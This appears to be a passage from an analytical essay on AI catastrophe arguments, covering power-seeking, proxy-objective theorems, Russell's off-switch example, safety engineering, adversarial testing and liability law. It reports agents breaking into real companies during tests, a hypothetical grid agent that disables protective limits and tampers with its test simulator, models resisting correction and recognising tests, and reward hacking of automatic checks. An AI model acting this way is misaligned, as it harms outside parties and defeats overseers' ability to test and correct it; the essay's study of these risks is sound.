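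Disempowering humanity is a much larger step than attacking a company. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation states, which may seek power without trying to obliterate every competitor, because they give at least some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. But Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that modest aims don't guarantee safety, since a system that cares only about its own score could take control from people if that became the most reliable way to secure the score. This resembles the bias against leaving things to chance that Gallow describes, but it requires a system that can take over at little risk to itself, because a risky attempt would endanger the score it was meant to protect.

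### Competence as the source of danger

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue for a similar danger without assuming that agents seek power. Their model has three steps:

1. A designer sets a proxy that scores outcomes but not the actions that lead to them. The paper calls such objectives consequentialist.
2. An agent learns how its environment works.
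3. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

They define a catastrophe as any result below a threshold set between two baselines. One is the best result available to a policy that uses no knowledge of the world or of the designer's wishes. An untrained humanoid robot, for instance, would fall over and lie there, leaving the world much as it was. The other is the result of expertly pursuing an objective unrelated to what the designer wants. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random scoring of camera images might rearrange the world beyond recognition.

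In this model, the danger comes from competence. The paper's example is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Acting at random, it would struggle to get a single code change accepted. A highly capable agent, rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests, could loosen the limits that trigger protective shutdowns, which cause most outages, and then alter the simulator so that the tests still passed. Outages would fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout would rise. Designers could rule out this trick once they knew about it, but the paper argues that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

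The main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about the designer's wishes a safe proxy must contain. In the simplest case,

bits needed ≥ (1/a) × [v log₂(v/p) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − p))]

where p is the share of outcomes that are safe, v is the required chance of a safe result, and a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome at all. The part in square brackets grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/a is there because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so the proxy has to identify many safe ones.

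Suppose that one outcome in a thousand is safe, one in a million is attainable, and the designer wants a safe result at least half the time. The term in square brackets is then about 4 bits, so the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, roughly the text of a novel. For a real coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest the proxy would need millions or billions of terabytes, which no designer could supply.

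The estimate is questionable because it starts from the terabytes it might take to describe one outcome in full, including every log and request. The theorem concerns the information needed to pick out *some* safe outcome, which could be far less if many are safe. The formula gives only a minimum, so half a megabyte might not be enough. Still, the claim that the requirement is impossibly large depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

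### How well the theorem fits real systems

The basic theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Real preferences aren't like that, since a designer who wants to avoid a blackout on Monday also wants to avoid one on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes form groups of equal value. They argue that grouping helps little, because similar outcomes will be about equally hard to attain.

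That is doubtful for broad groups of outcomes. "The grid runs much as it did yesterday" covers a vast number of detailed outcomes, and the agent can nearly always reach one of them by leaving the code unchanged. When *a* is close to 1, the minimum shrinks to a few bits. An agent that changes nothing is safe but useless, so the serious difficulty concerns outcomes that are both new and good.

The paper's theoretical model also has a fixed objective and an agent that maximises it perfectly. Developers can revise objectives, and the paper recommends research on systems that keep learning what people want. Maier and colleagues argue that training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective. The theorem therefore describes real models less accurately, but this is not necessarily reassuring, because the resulting errors are another departure from what people wanted.

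Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to any objective that current industrial methods produce. They acknowledge, however, that companies usually stop training early and then release models with fixed parameters. Such models aren't explicitly maximising anything when people use them, though they might behave as if they were. Barnett and Gillen's *Without fundamental advances misalignment and catastrophe* argues that AI capable of difficult new science will behave roughly as if it were maximising something, because people have to specify such tasks by their outcomes and the system has to overcome obstacles that nobody foresaw.

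The break-ins of 2026 partly fit the description of a relentless maximiser. Blocked agents kept looking for other routes, but Anthropic's research model soon gave up when it could do so without penalty.

The paper's most practical result concerns limits on capability. The agent now maximises

λ × expected proxy score − distance from the starting policies

where the distance is the KL divergence and λ sets the strength of optimisation. However little information the proxy contains, there is some proxy and some λ above zero that give a better result than no optimisation. The only condition is that some of the starting policies are better than others. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law, because too much capability brings catastrophe and the right amount brings a benefit. It doesn't tell a designer how to find that amount, and the guaranteed benefit could be tiny. Gao's experiments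 found a similar rise and fall, but with a gold model to show where the peak was.

### Why a simple model can't settle the question

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson ask what kind of model could test the claim that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. A direct experiment is out of the question because a positive result would kill everyone. They call the claim the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law and take no position on whether it is true. It is weak because it concerns only the limit of extreme optimisation, so it could be true even if no machine ever came close to that limit.

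Their method is to look at what the argument relies on and require a model to include it. A model can be crude and still help. To judge whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves, for example, a model can leave out a great deal, but not the Moon's motion. For extinction, they require the following:

- People, happiness and harm must be built out of simpler parts. A model with two buttons marked "help" and "harm" is uninformative.
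- The agent must be able to modify or dismantle almost anything.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- The agent must have a possible way round restrictions, such as using other agents, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions or exploiting something its designers did not foresee.

CoastRunners partly meets the last requirement, since nobody foresaw the boat's circling, but a wrecked boat does not represent extinction. Researchers must also have tried to make the model match reality. For a rigorous proof, they must be able to work out nearly optimal strategies, which they can do for simple decision problems and some forms of poker but not for a simulation of the whole world. A model with all the required features may therefore be too complicated to solve.

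By these standards, the robot's two rooms and Marklund's outcomes are both too simple, because neither model contains people who depend on their surroundings to stay alive. Neither can therefore show that extreme optimisation would kill them. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to show whether the risk is real. That should make both those who accept the risk and those who dismiss it less confident. Researchers can still test parts of the argument, such as whether agents resist shutdown, without modelling extinction.

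### Losing control to measurable goals

A whole society could also lose control gradually, rather than to one powerful machine. In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) argues that machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure, so those goals increasingly take priority over ones they can't measure. For example, a police force might use AI to reduce complaints and make citizens feel safer. At first it would do this by preventing crime, but later it might suppress complaints and hide its failures. If companies and governments did the same, people could lose the ability to steer society while the official figures still looked good.

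The essay also describes a more violent route to catastrophe. Training might accidentally produce systems that seek influence, and unless people remove them, these would spread because they are good at gaining power. This could happen without anyone intending it, just as natural selection favours organisms that survive and expand.

Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, objected in the comments on Christiano's essay that its wording hides a conflict involving force. He cited a Vox article that read the essay as describing human irrelevance without a military takeover. Shulman argued that by the time people had lost control, any effective army would be robotic, so AI systems in conflict with humanity would control military force that people could not overcome.

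Christiano agreed about the violent route and had meant "influence" to include control of the military. On the slower route, he did not expect killer robots to be an early concern. Developers could train systems to act in ways that people would rate as acceptable on video, and the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong. Shulman replied that a system might tamper with the camera. Christiano thought weaker AI systems could probably recognise signs of tampering, at least for a long time.

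They also disagreed about how stable the slower route is. Shulman expected people to use AI to undo the damage if they had fairly trustworthy systems, and otherwise to lose nearly all control. Christiano thought a robot takeover might follow within roughly a year of things going badly wrong, but Christiano's median expectation was that people would avoid catastrophe altogether.

Shulman's objection is right about the final stage, because people who still held enough force could shut the systems down. Christiano's slower route is more useful for explaining why they might not do so while they still could. Its weakness is that other people would have a reason to expose false figures. A newspaper can interview victims of crime, and an opposition party can campaign on what the victims report. For the decline to continue, those institutions would have to fail as well, perhaps because they too had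 come to pursue proxies such as clicks or poll ratings.

### Which premises the evidence bears on

The evidence is strongest for flawed goals. Researchers have found them in games, healthcare, chatbots and social media, and the American health algorithm affected decisions about real patients. Few of these cases show whether a flaw would remain harmful as a system got better at understanding what people meant.

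Some evidence suggests that AI systems pursue instrumental goals. OpenAI's agents collected passwords they had no immediate use for, which looks like gathering resources. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from an American think tank, reports that models in staged tests have hidden capabilities, weakened oversight, resisted correction and used coercion. It adds that no study has shown that a released frontier model has a lasting objective incompatible with human safety or control. The tests therefore support the claim that models sometimes use dangerous means, but not the stronger claim that they seek as much power as possible.

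The break-ins show that agents can defeat the security of real companies without help. For a permanent loss of control, an agent would have to keep what it had gained despite people determined to remove it, and the break-ins don't show that an agent could do this.

The record on correction is mixed. OpenAI began to withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update within days, but its leaders missed an early warning before the attack on Hugging Face. The systems in these cases could not stop people who had decided to correct them, so we can learn little from them about a system that could.

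## Whether safety analysis must assume malevolence

Arguments about whether AI is malevolent often mix up two claims. One is that a system seeks to harm others as an end in itself. The other is that people should test the system as if it might work against the test. A bank counts every cashier's till each evening, even if it suspects no one of stealing, because the count takes little time and a thief looks much like an honest cashier.

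A malevolent system could also be easy to test. A vicious dog doesn't know when a vet is assessing its temper, so an ordinary examination will show that it is vicious.

There is little evidence so far that AI systems are malevolent. Training on flawed rewards has made some models hostile in experiments, but none reliably sought harm for its own sake. Testing models with suspicion therefore needs a different justification.

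### A drive that nobody built in

The psychologist Steven Pinker has long argued that people who fear an AI takeover mistake a human trait for a feature of intelligence. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) describes intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goal has to come from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." Natural selection gave people both reasoning and a desire to beat rivals, but engineers need not combine them. *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science article Pinker adapted from a 2018 book, compares the fear to worrying that jets, having surpassed eagles at flying, will one day swoop down and seize cattle.

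The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They argue that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Orangutans are clever but live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. They conclude that dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence, and that AI had no need to evolve a survival instinct because it never went through natural selection.

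The animal examples do show that intelligence can exist without a drive to dominate. The point that AI systems did not evolve by natural selection is less reassuring than it was in 2019, because language models learn from text written by humans, who did.

Yudkowsky is far more worried about AI than any of them, but he agrees with them about the drive. The New Atlantis' *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence* quotes him dismissing robot rebellion as "silly", because the impulse behind it comes from human tribal politics. They disagree about whether a machine needs such a drive to be dangerous.

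### The robot that only fetches coffee

In a 2019 exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell argued that safety analysis doesn't have to assume malevolence. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Russell pointed out that the robot's best policy is to press the button, with "no hatred, no desire for power" involved.

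Let the coffee be worth 1, and let q be the chance that the person switches the robot off before the coffee arrives. The robot's expected value is 1 − q if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button, so pressing is better even when q is one in a million.

Zador replied that attacking people is risky because others may retaliate. If others would stop the robot with probability s, pressing the button earns 1 − s, which is better than leaving the person alone only when s is smaller than q. LeCun replied that designers would add a safeguard to the objective, and compared leaving it out to building a car without brakes. If the safeguard is a penalty of K for pressing the button, pressing earns 1 − K, so the robot leaves the person alone whenever K is larger than q.

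Both replies work in the case of the button. But Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch, and Russell answered that people want to avoid this too. A penalty for harming people would not rule out the forcefield, so the designers would need another penalty for that, and perhaps others for tricks nobody has thought of.

LeCun and Russell then argued about Facebook. LeCun said that the company had stopped maximising clicks years earlier and had since dropped time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell took this as support for his view, because the company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. The example supports both views, since it shows that companies choose bad objectives and can replace them.

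Russell's algebra shows that a machine can have a reason to harm people without any ill will, but not how often real machines will have one. The broader argument that almost any goal leads to power-seeking is still disputed, and Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, suspects that it is too vague to have predicted much.

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, thought the disagreement was about whether people can close the gap between a system's objective and what they want. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, while Russell might not. If failure would kill 8 billion people, a 0.1 per cent chance of it means an expected loss of 8 million lives. People who agree on the odds could therefore still differ on how much caution is justified.

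### Whether testing takes care of it

In Popular Science, Pinker separately argues that stories in which a machine carries out a badly chosen goal are "self-refuting". He says they require people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to hand it control without testing it, and an AI that can rewire brains but can't understand a plain request.

Pinker's point about understanding is largely correct, but it offers less protection than he suggests. Many of OpenAI's agents understood that attacking Hugging Face was wrong but joined in anyway. Training affects what a model acts on as well as what it understands.

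The point about testing has a different weakness, which is that testing is a safe way to find faults only if the system can't do damage during the test. The agents that broke into real companies in 2026 did so during tests.

In 2015 Pinker also asked why an AI would want to disable its safeguards. One possible answer comes from Marklund's electricity-grid agent, which would loosen protective limits simply because doing so raised its score.

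Pinker's *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) accepts in its subheading that AI's dangers are real, but calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", starting with the paperclip maximiser. Two months later, Pinker again separated AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Both letters are part of his dispute with the blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

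Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that Pinker has repeatedly underestimated how much the next generation of models would improve. That is a fair criticism of the forecasts, but it doesn't undermine the distinction between ability and motive, since a model can become more capable without acquiring new motives. It is a stronger objection to another claim in Pinker's 2015 essay, that slow progress in AI would leave plenty of time for feedback.

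People who disagree about AI's motives can still agree about its makers. Pinker and Nate Soares both signed *The MisAnthropic Statement* in November 2026. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI and of a "reckless attempt to amass power". Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky helped to found.

### Looking for hazards instead of motives

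Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analyses danger without asking about motives. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats an accident as a failure of control, in which people and machines did not keep a process within safe limits. Older methods often treat it as a chain of broken parts, but an accident can happen even when every part works. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its legs jolted a sensor as they unfolded, and the software registered the resulting signal as touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground.

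Leveson's method starts with the losses people want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. The analyst then maps who or what controls each part of the process and considers four ways each control could be unsafe. Anthropic's four security exercises happen to provide an example of each way.

| How a control can be unsafe | What happened in the exercises |
|---|---|
| Nobody applies it when it is needed | Nobody had closed the internet connection |
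| Somebody applies it when it does harm | The instructions told the models that they had no internet access |
| It comes at the wrong time | The test environment shut down a target while a model was still working on it |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Models could act for 10 to 34 hours without human intervention |

Engineers could fix all these faults without knowing why the models acted as they did. Closing the connection would have protected the outside companies whether the model was confused, reckless or hostile.

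But this analysis alone would not explain why Opus 4.7 attacked a company it knew was real. In its revised diagnosis, Anthropic blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the set-up, and these faults in the models would remain after the connection was closed. A list of unsafe controls can also be incomplete, and a system that searches hard for a high score may find one that the analyst missed.

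### Planning for the worst case

Security engineers expect attackers to look for gaps. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. In *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), Ross Anderson and Roger Needham compared designing security protocols to programming a computer controlled by Satan, which gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment. They contrasted this with most engineering, which they likened to programming Murphy's computer, where anything that can go wrong eventually will.

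An optimiser can exploit a weakness in a system without any intent to cause harm. If exploiting the weakness raises its score, enough searching will lead the optimiser to it. This makes an optimiser a little like an attacker, so a system designed only for chance hazards, as a bridge is designed for strong wind, may not be safe from it.

Planning for the worst case doesn't imply that anyone is attacking now. People put passwords on accounts that nobody has ever tried to break into. Similarly, some AI developers and outside researchers plan for a model that works against its overseers, without claiming that any current model would.

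Safety engineers have traditionally dealt with mistakes by well-meaning people, and security engineers with deliberate acts by hostile ones. William Young and Leveson argued in 2014 that both should start from the losses to be prevented. A valve closed at the wrong moment does the same damage whether the cause was a tired operator or a saboteur.

### What 1,000 clean tests show

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests on a system and it passes them all. How reassuring this is depends on what makes the system fail.

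If it fails at random, with the same probability p each time, the chance of 1,000 clean results is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

This probability drops below 5 per cent once p is above about 0.3 per cent. If the tests are independent and typical of real use, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. That may still be too high, because a system that handles a million requests a day could fail about 3,000 times a day.

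Now suppose that the system recognises every test and misbehaves only in real use. It will pass all 1,000 tests, but so will a harmless system, so the results can't distinguish the two. A developer who initially thought there was a 1 per cent chance of such an adversary should still think so after these tests, and after another 10,000 of the same kind.

An adversary that misbehaves only in real use is certain to pass every test only if it recognises every test. If it mistakes one test in 100 for real use and misbehaves there, its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is about one in 23,000. If it mistakes one in 1,000, its chance is 37 per cent. It is therefore well worth making tests hard to distinguish from ordinary work. A cautious adversary could behave well whenever it was in doubt, but then it would also behave well in much of its real work.

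A system can recognise a test and behave differently without ill will, as Ofria's digital organisms did. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants future AI to keep human values whether or not it believes people are supervising it (*An Alien Mind*, 2026), but openly supervised tests can't confirm that it would keep them when it believes it is unsupervised.

An optimiser without any intention to mislead falls between these cases. Suppose an agent attempts a hard programming task, submits each attempt to an automatic check, and tries again until something passes. One attempt in 1,000 is right. Ten in 1,000 are wrong but pass anyway, and the rest fail. The share of accepted results that are wrong is

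1% / (1% + 0.1%) ≈ 91%

The check stops about 99 per cent of wrong attempts, but right attempts are so rare that the wrong ones it misses still outnumber them.

| Attempts that are right | Attempts that are wrong but pass | Accepted results that are wrong | Average attempts before one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 1% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 1% | 9% | 9 |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 91% | 91 |
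| None | 1% | 100% | 100 |

A developer who measured the check on easy tasks would find that 99 in 100 accepted results were right. They could then badly overestimate how often accepted results are right on hard tasks, since every accepted result is wrong when the task is impossible.

If the agent had to stop after ten attempts, 91 per cent of accepted results would still be wrong, but on about nine tasks in ten nothing would pass and the agent would have to report failure. A second, independent check helps more. If it accepts every right answer and catches 99 per cent of the errors that passed the first check, only 9 per cent of accepted results would be wrong.

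The second check works best if the agent never learns its verdicts, because training could otherwise teach the agent to pass that check too. Training on the original check would also remove a useful warning, the 90 failures that now come before a pass. About ten in eleven of the rewarded attempts are wrong, so training would make the tricks behind them more common until the agent passed on the first try.

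The same reasoning applies to the 1,000 clean tests. If the developer trained the system on them, a clean record may mainly show that training worked. If the tests are new and as hard as the real work, the limit of about 0.3 per cent is reasonable again.

### What each assumption costs if it is wrong

The three assumptions often lead to the same precaution. Giving an agent access only to what its task requires reduces the damage from a typing error, a flawed score or a hostile plan. In other cases the choice of assumption matters.

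| Assumption | Sensible response | Cost if the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are random | Run more typical tests, and have several copies of the system vote | The copies may share a flaw, and good test results may not carry over to real use |
| The system exploits its score | Keep some checks hidden, test it on impossible tasks, limit retries and reward it for admitting failure | Some wasted effort if failures are random, and false confidence if the system recognises the hidden checks |
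| The system works against its testers | Assume that it knows the tests, restrict its access and don't rely on its explanations | Useful work is lost, and investigators may look for a plot while a bad score goes unrepaired |

Majority voting among copies of an AI system is a useful safeguard only if the copies don't all fail in the same cases. If three copies each fail 1 per cent of the time, independently, at least two will fail together only about 0.03 per cent of the time. If all three have learned the same trick, they will fail together 1 per cent of the time, and the vote gives no protection.

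The Google training run that accidentally penalised reasoning about shortcuts is another example. The model's reasoning mentioned shortcuts less often, which someone who expected random faults would have counted as progress. Someone who expected the model to exploit its score would have checked whether it was still taking the shortcuts.

Treating a system as an adversary can also lead people to misread it. Pachocki reports that the agents in the Hugging Face attack followed a rule against social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access. A determined human attacker would have had no reason to avoid such a useful method. The agents broke other rules, and an investigator who assumed total hostility would not have looked for the reason they followed this one.

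Even a small chance that a system is hostile can justify a precaution. Suppose the chance is 1 per cent and a precaution would prevent half of the harm a hostile system would do. The precaution is worth taking if that harm would be more than 200 times as great as the burden of the precaution. A developer can accept this and still think the system is 99 per cent likely not to be hostile. The calculation becomes much less useful if the possible harm has no limit, because it then justifies almost any precaution, including ones that create dangers of their own.

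LeCun proposed defensive AI systems to police rogue ones. Bengio inferred that Russell worried the defenders would also be armed and could have flawed objectives too. Pachocki thinks the need to defend against other AI is the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly, but warns that it must not become an excuse for recklessness. Fear of hostile AI built by others can therefore push developers to take risks with their own systems.

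### Law without a guilty mind

Long before AI, lawmakers had to deal with harm where intent could not be proved, and they have often done so by judging conduct and effects. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act takes this approach, banning AI systems that use certain manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

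The words "or the effect" mean that a company can break the rule without aiming to distort anyone's behaviour. Under the Act's introductory text, the company need not have intended the harm either. But the article also describes the banned techniques as "purposefully manipulative or deceptive", and if a chatbot learned to manipulate from users' ratings, a defendant could argue that nobody had that purpose. In its guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission takes a broader view and recognises that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training, including by gaming human feedback. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which may read "purposefully" more narrowly.

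The threshold of significant harm also excludes many lesser harms. It probably would not cover a chatbot whose flattery made someone less willing to make up after a quarrel, though it probably would cover one that urged a real recovering addict to take methamphetamine, as a chatbot did with a simulated user in Williams and Carroll's experiment.

American consumer law gives intent even less weight. Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement, a company's claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and to affect their choices. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, or that anyone believed the claim. The shopping assistant in *Machine Bullshit*, which told people that products had features they lacked, would be a straightforward case if a real shop used it.

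This standard is broader than functional deception because it also covers honest mistakes that bring the seller no benefit. That suits a regulator whose first task is to stop the misleading claim. Knowledge matters more for punishment. To win civil penalties for a breach of one of its rules, the Commission generally has to show that the company knew, or should be taken to have known, that its conduct was unlawful. A private fraud claim usually requires proof that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth.

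A Canadian case shows how a tribunal can deal with a chatbot's mistake without examining the chatbot's state of mind. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$650 in damages. The tribunal also rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

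The American law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin turned this approach into a general theory in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They worry that where liability depends on intention, a company could escape it by replacing a person with software. For example, an American politician who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. If a chatbot produces a false story that the politician took bribes, there may be no speaker with either state of mind.

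Ayres and Balkin propose to judge AI programs by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and to hold the people and companies behind them responsible. A court could ask whether the chatbot's maker had taken reasonable steps to reduce such inventions. Courts can also presume that people intend the foreseeable results of their actions, which would make it harder for a company to blame its software after ignoring reports that it misled customers.

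Brookings similarly calls for liability rules, along with stress tests and incident reports. It argues that regulators can't rely on methods built for simpler products, because an AI agent could learn to avoid whatever pattern triggers their oversight. This would be adversarial in effect, but the argument requires only that the agent optimises an objective.

### Objections to leaving intent out

One objection is that a rule about effects can punish people who did nothing wrong. Almost any persuasive text will mislead someone, and a company liable for every resulting false belief might withdraw a useful service. This objection is serious against strict liability, which makes even careful companies pay damages. It is weaker against a standard of reasonable care, though courts would still have to decide what care is reasonable for a technology that changes every few months.

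Another objection is that recording only an action's effect leaves out its cause, which is the most useful fact for predicting what the agent will do next. Suppose one agent deletes a file because of a typing error, and a second deletes it because the file contains a test that its code can't pass. The damage is identical, but if someone restores the file, only the second agent is likely to delete it again. It may also look for a way round any lock on the file.

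This is a good reason to use "intention" in Ward and colleagues' limited sense, to mean what a choice depends on. An investigator can change what the agent would gain from deleting the file and see whether it still deletes it.

Safety analysis that does not assume malevolent AI must still allow for malevolent users. A guard against accidental misuse may be useless against someone who is trying to get around it. Pachocki expects the line between misuse and a system's own misconduct to blur, because an agent that somebody has trained to do harm may go further than that person intended.

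Finally, a future system might be malevolent, and analysts who had stopped considering malevolence could mistake it for an ordinary optimiser. They would then fix how it was scored, but the harm would continue because the score hadn't caused it. Analysts can tell the two apart by testing whether the system will accept a lower score to hurt someone.
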